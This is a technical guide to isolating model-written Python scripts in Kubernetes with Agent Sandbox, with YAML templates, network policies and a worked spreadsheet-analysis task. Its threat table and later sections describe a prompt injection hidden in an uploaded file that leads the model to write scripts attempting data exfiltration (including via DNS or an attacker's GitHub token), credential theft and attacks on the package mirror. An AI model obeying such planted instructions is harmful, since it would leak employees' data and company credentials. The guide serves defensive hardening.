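The default network policy protects the rest of the cluster better than it protects the data in the sandbox, because a script can still upload that data to any public website. It may also leave some internal addresses reachable. The pull request that proposed this default (vicentefb, 2026) blocked the usual private ranges, but a reviewer objected that some clusters use other ranges for their pods. The proposal left the operators of those clusters to write their own rules.

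### Maturity and supported versions

The project has moved quickly. Kuo (2026), in *[ANNOUNCE] Agent Sandbox updates*, listed releases up to 0.4.3 on May 1, and the current installation instructions use version 1.0.2. But the objects are still in beta (v1beta1), and some of the project's examples use the older alpha format.

Agent Sandbox requires Kubernetes 1.25 or later, and the maintainers recommend 1.29 or later. They test each release with the newest Kubernetes version but don't regularly test the versions in between. A company on an older version should therefore test upgrades itself.

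### A code-execution pod for the example cluster

Suppose a data analysis application in "apps" lets employees upload a spreadsheet and ask questions about it, and the model writes Python scripts to answer them. The administrator creates a namespace called "code" for these scripts and labels it to enforce the restricted pod security level. She also adds network policies that deny incoming and outgoing traffic by default.

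The scripts may need Python libraries, so the company runs a package mirror, a server with copies of public packages, in a namespace called "packages". This template allows access to the mirror and nothing else:

```yaml
apiVersion: extensions.agents.x-k8s.io/v1beta1
kind: SandboxTemplate
metadata:
  name: python
  namespace: code
spec:
  podTemplate:
    spec:
      runtimeClassName: gvisor
      automountServiceAccountToken: false
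      dnsPolicy: None
      dnsConfig:
        nameservers: ["127.0.0.1"]
      hostAliases:
      - ip: 10.96.0.50
        hostnames: ["packages.example.com"]
      securityContext:
        runAsNonRoot: true
        runAsUser: 3000
        runAsGroup: 3000
        seccompProfile:
          type: RuntimeDefault
      containers:
      - name: python
        image: registry.example.com/code-runner@sha256:DIGEST
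        env:
        - name: HOME
          value: /work
        - name: PIP_INDEX_URL
          value: https://packages.example.com/simple
        securityContext:
          allowPrivilegeEscalation: false
          capabilities:
            drop: ["ALL"]
        resources:
          limits:
            cpu: "1"
            memory: 1Gi
            ephemeral-storage: 2Gi
        volumeMounts:
        - name: work
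          mountPath: /work
      volumes:
      - name: work
        emptyDir:
          sizeLimit: 1Gi
  networkPolicy:
    ingress:
    - from:
      - namespaceSelector:
          matchLabels:
            kubernetes.io/metadata.name: apps
        podSelector:
          matchLabels:
            app: analyst
      ports:
      - protocol: TCP
        port: 8080
    egress:
    - to:
      - namespaceSelector:
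          matchLabels:
            kubernetes.io/metadata.name: packages
        podSelector:
          matchLabels:
            app: package-mirror
      ports:
      - protocol: TCP
        port: 8443
```

The image contains a small web server that accepts a script and a file on port 8080 and returns the output. The name "gvisor" refers to a RuntimeClass object, which the administrator has to create after installing gVisor on the nodes that will run these pods.

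Agent Sandbox's *Warm Pool Quickstart* lists a hardened template that permits only DNS. A script could still send data out through DNS lookups, so the template above doesn't use DNS. Its hostAliases field writes the address of the mirror's Service into the pod's hosts file. Every other lookup goes to the pod's own local address, where no DNS server answers.

An administrator can cut off the network completely by replacing the egress rule with `egress: []`. Deleting the whole `networkPolicy` field would instead make the controller apply its default, which allows access to the public internet.

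The pool and a claim are short:

```yaml
apiVersion: extensions.agents.x-k8s.io/v1beta1
kind: SandboxWarmPool
metadata:
  name: python
  namespace: code
spec:
  replicas: 2
  sandboxTemplateRef:
    name: python
---
apiVersion: extensions.agents.x-k8s.io/v1beta1
kind: SandboxClaim
metadata:
  name: task-4817
  namespace: code
spec:
  warmPoolRef:
    name: python
  lifecycle:
    shutdownTime: "2026-10-07T14:10:00Z"
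    shutdownPolicy: Delete
```

The analyst application needs a service account that can create, read and delete SandboxClaims in the "code" namespace. The account should not be allowed to create Sandboxes or pods, because the application could then write its own specification and leave out gVisor. A ResourceQuota in "code" limits how many sandboxes an attacker could start after taking over the application.

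The project also offers a ValidatingAdmissionPolicy that rejects any Sandbox without gVisor, resource limits and several other protections. Three details in Agent Sandbox's *Secure Sandbox Admission Policy (VAP)* need care:

- Two of its rules require settings specific to Google's Kubernetes service, so other clusters have to remove them.
- Its example of a compliant sandbox omits the seccomp filter and the ban on privilege escalation. The restricted level would reject that pod.
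- It presents "hostNetwork: false" as a way to block the metadata service. Pods with their own network address can often reach that service too, so the egress policy is still necessary.

### Why the code needs its own pod and namespace

Running the interpreter as a second container in the vLLM pod would let a script connect to vLLM locally, where neither the gateway nor a network policy can stop it. vLLM would also gain whatever outbound access the scripts needed.

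A separate pod in "llm" avoids the shared address but leaves other problems. The analyst application would need permission to create claims in the same namespace as the model server. An administrator who made a template there could also mount vLLM's API key by mistake. That can't happen in "code", because a pod can use only the Secrets in its own namespace. A template with the label "app: vllm" would also add its sandboxes to the "vllm" Service. Claims can't add that label, because the controller accepts only labels with approved prefixes.

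The sandboxes should also stay off vLLM's nodes, in case a script escapes from gVisor.

### One task from start to finish

An employee uploads sales.csv and asks for a forecast. The script needs statsmodels, a statistics library that isn't in the image.

1. The analyst application sends the question and the column names to the gateway. vLLM returns a script, which nobody has run yet.
2. The application creates a claim. The controller assigns a sandbox, and the claim's status shows the pod's address.
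3. The application sends the script and sales.csv to port 8080. The sandbox needs no password for the company's storage, because the file arrives with the request.
4. The script installs statsmodels from the mirror, reads the file and saves a chart in /work.
5. The web server in the sandbox returns the chart in its reply, which needs no egress rule.
6. The application deletes the claim. The sandbox disappears with the script, the library and the employee's data.

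If sales.csv contained a hidden instruction and the model followed it, the script might attempt much more:

| The script tries to | Result | Setting responsible |
|---|---|---|
| Install a library from the mirror | Allowed | Egress rule |
| Upload sales.csv to a public website | Refused | Egress rule, no DNS |
| Send a prompt to vLLM | Refused | Egress rule, and the ingress policy on "llm" |
| Read credentials from the metadata service | Normally refused | Egress rule |
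| List Secrets through the API server | Refused | No token, egress rule |
| Install system software as root | Refused | User 3000, no privilege escalation |
| Use 4 GiB of memory | The kernel stops the process | Memory limit |
| Run forever | The controller deletes the sandbox at 14:10 | Expiry time |
| Read another employee's file | Nothing to read | One sandbox for each task |
| Draw a false forecast | Allowed | None |

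A sandbox normally cannot reach the metadata service, but the exemption for the pod's own node could allow access, so the block needs to be tested from inside the sandbox.

### The cost in time and usefulness

Starting a new pod adds about a second, according to Kubernetes (2026), and a warm pool removes most of that delay. Agent Sandbox's *Performance Assessment* gives targets for a load test, not measured results: 90% of claims should be ready within 1 second and 99% within 5 seconds. The same guide puts the highest sustained refill rate of a single pool at about 70 to 85 sandboxes a second, far more than the company in the example needs.

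Waiting sandboxes take up capacity. Kubernetes reserves the full limit for a container that doesn't specify a smaller request, so the two waiting sandboxes reserve two processor cores and 2 GiB of memory. A claim that adds its own environment variables or storage can't use a waiting sandbox, so the controller has to start a new one.

The pool probably doesn't help the analyst much. The application can create the claim when it sends the question, so the pod starts during the several seconds the model needs to write a script. An agent that runs dozens of short tasks, each in a fresh sandbox, would benefit more.

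Losing network access is a bigger drawback. Vercel's *A sandbox without a network boundary is only half a sandbox* points out that an agent may need to clone a repository, query a database or call another model, and complete isolation prevents all of these. Often the application can do this work itself and pass the result to the sandbox, as it does with sales.csv.

Libraries can be supplied the same way. Vercel suggests installing them during a trusted setup phase and removing access to the registry before the generated code runs. In the example, the company could build the 50 or so most common libraries into the image and use "egress: []". Scripts that need other libraries would fail, so the administrator could offer a second template, with access to the mirror, for applications that often need them.

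### When a permitted destination is the weak point

An egress rule limits where a script can connect but not what it sends. Any script in "code" can send the package mirror malformed requests and try to exploit a flaw in it. If the company's build servers use the same mirror, a successful attacker could replace a package and gain control of those servers, which often hold far more valuable credentials than a sandbox. The sandboxes should therefore have a separate mirror that holds only approved packages. It should also reject uploads so that one script can't leave an employee's data there for another to collect.

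Rules based on domain names are useful when a sandbox needs a public site. AWS Labs' *Agent Sandbox on EKS* combines them with gVisor, and one of the project's examples uses Cilium to let one sandbox clone code from github.com while blocking another. But an attacker may also have a GitHub account, and a script containing that account's access token could upload data to the attacker's repository.

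Agents that have to call a model from inside the sandbox should do so through the gateway rather than connect directly to port 8000. A proxy outside the sandbox can add the API key to each request, so the script never has access to the key. The script can still use the model while it runs, so the gateway needs a spending or usage limit for that key.

The analyst application is also exposed, because it receives whatever the script returns. Unlike the sandbox, it has a gateway key and permission to create claims. If it passes the script's output back to the model, hidden instructions in that output may shape the next script. If it displays the output as a web page, code in the page could run in the employee's browser. The application should accept only the formats it expects, such as a size-limited PNG for a chart.
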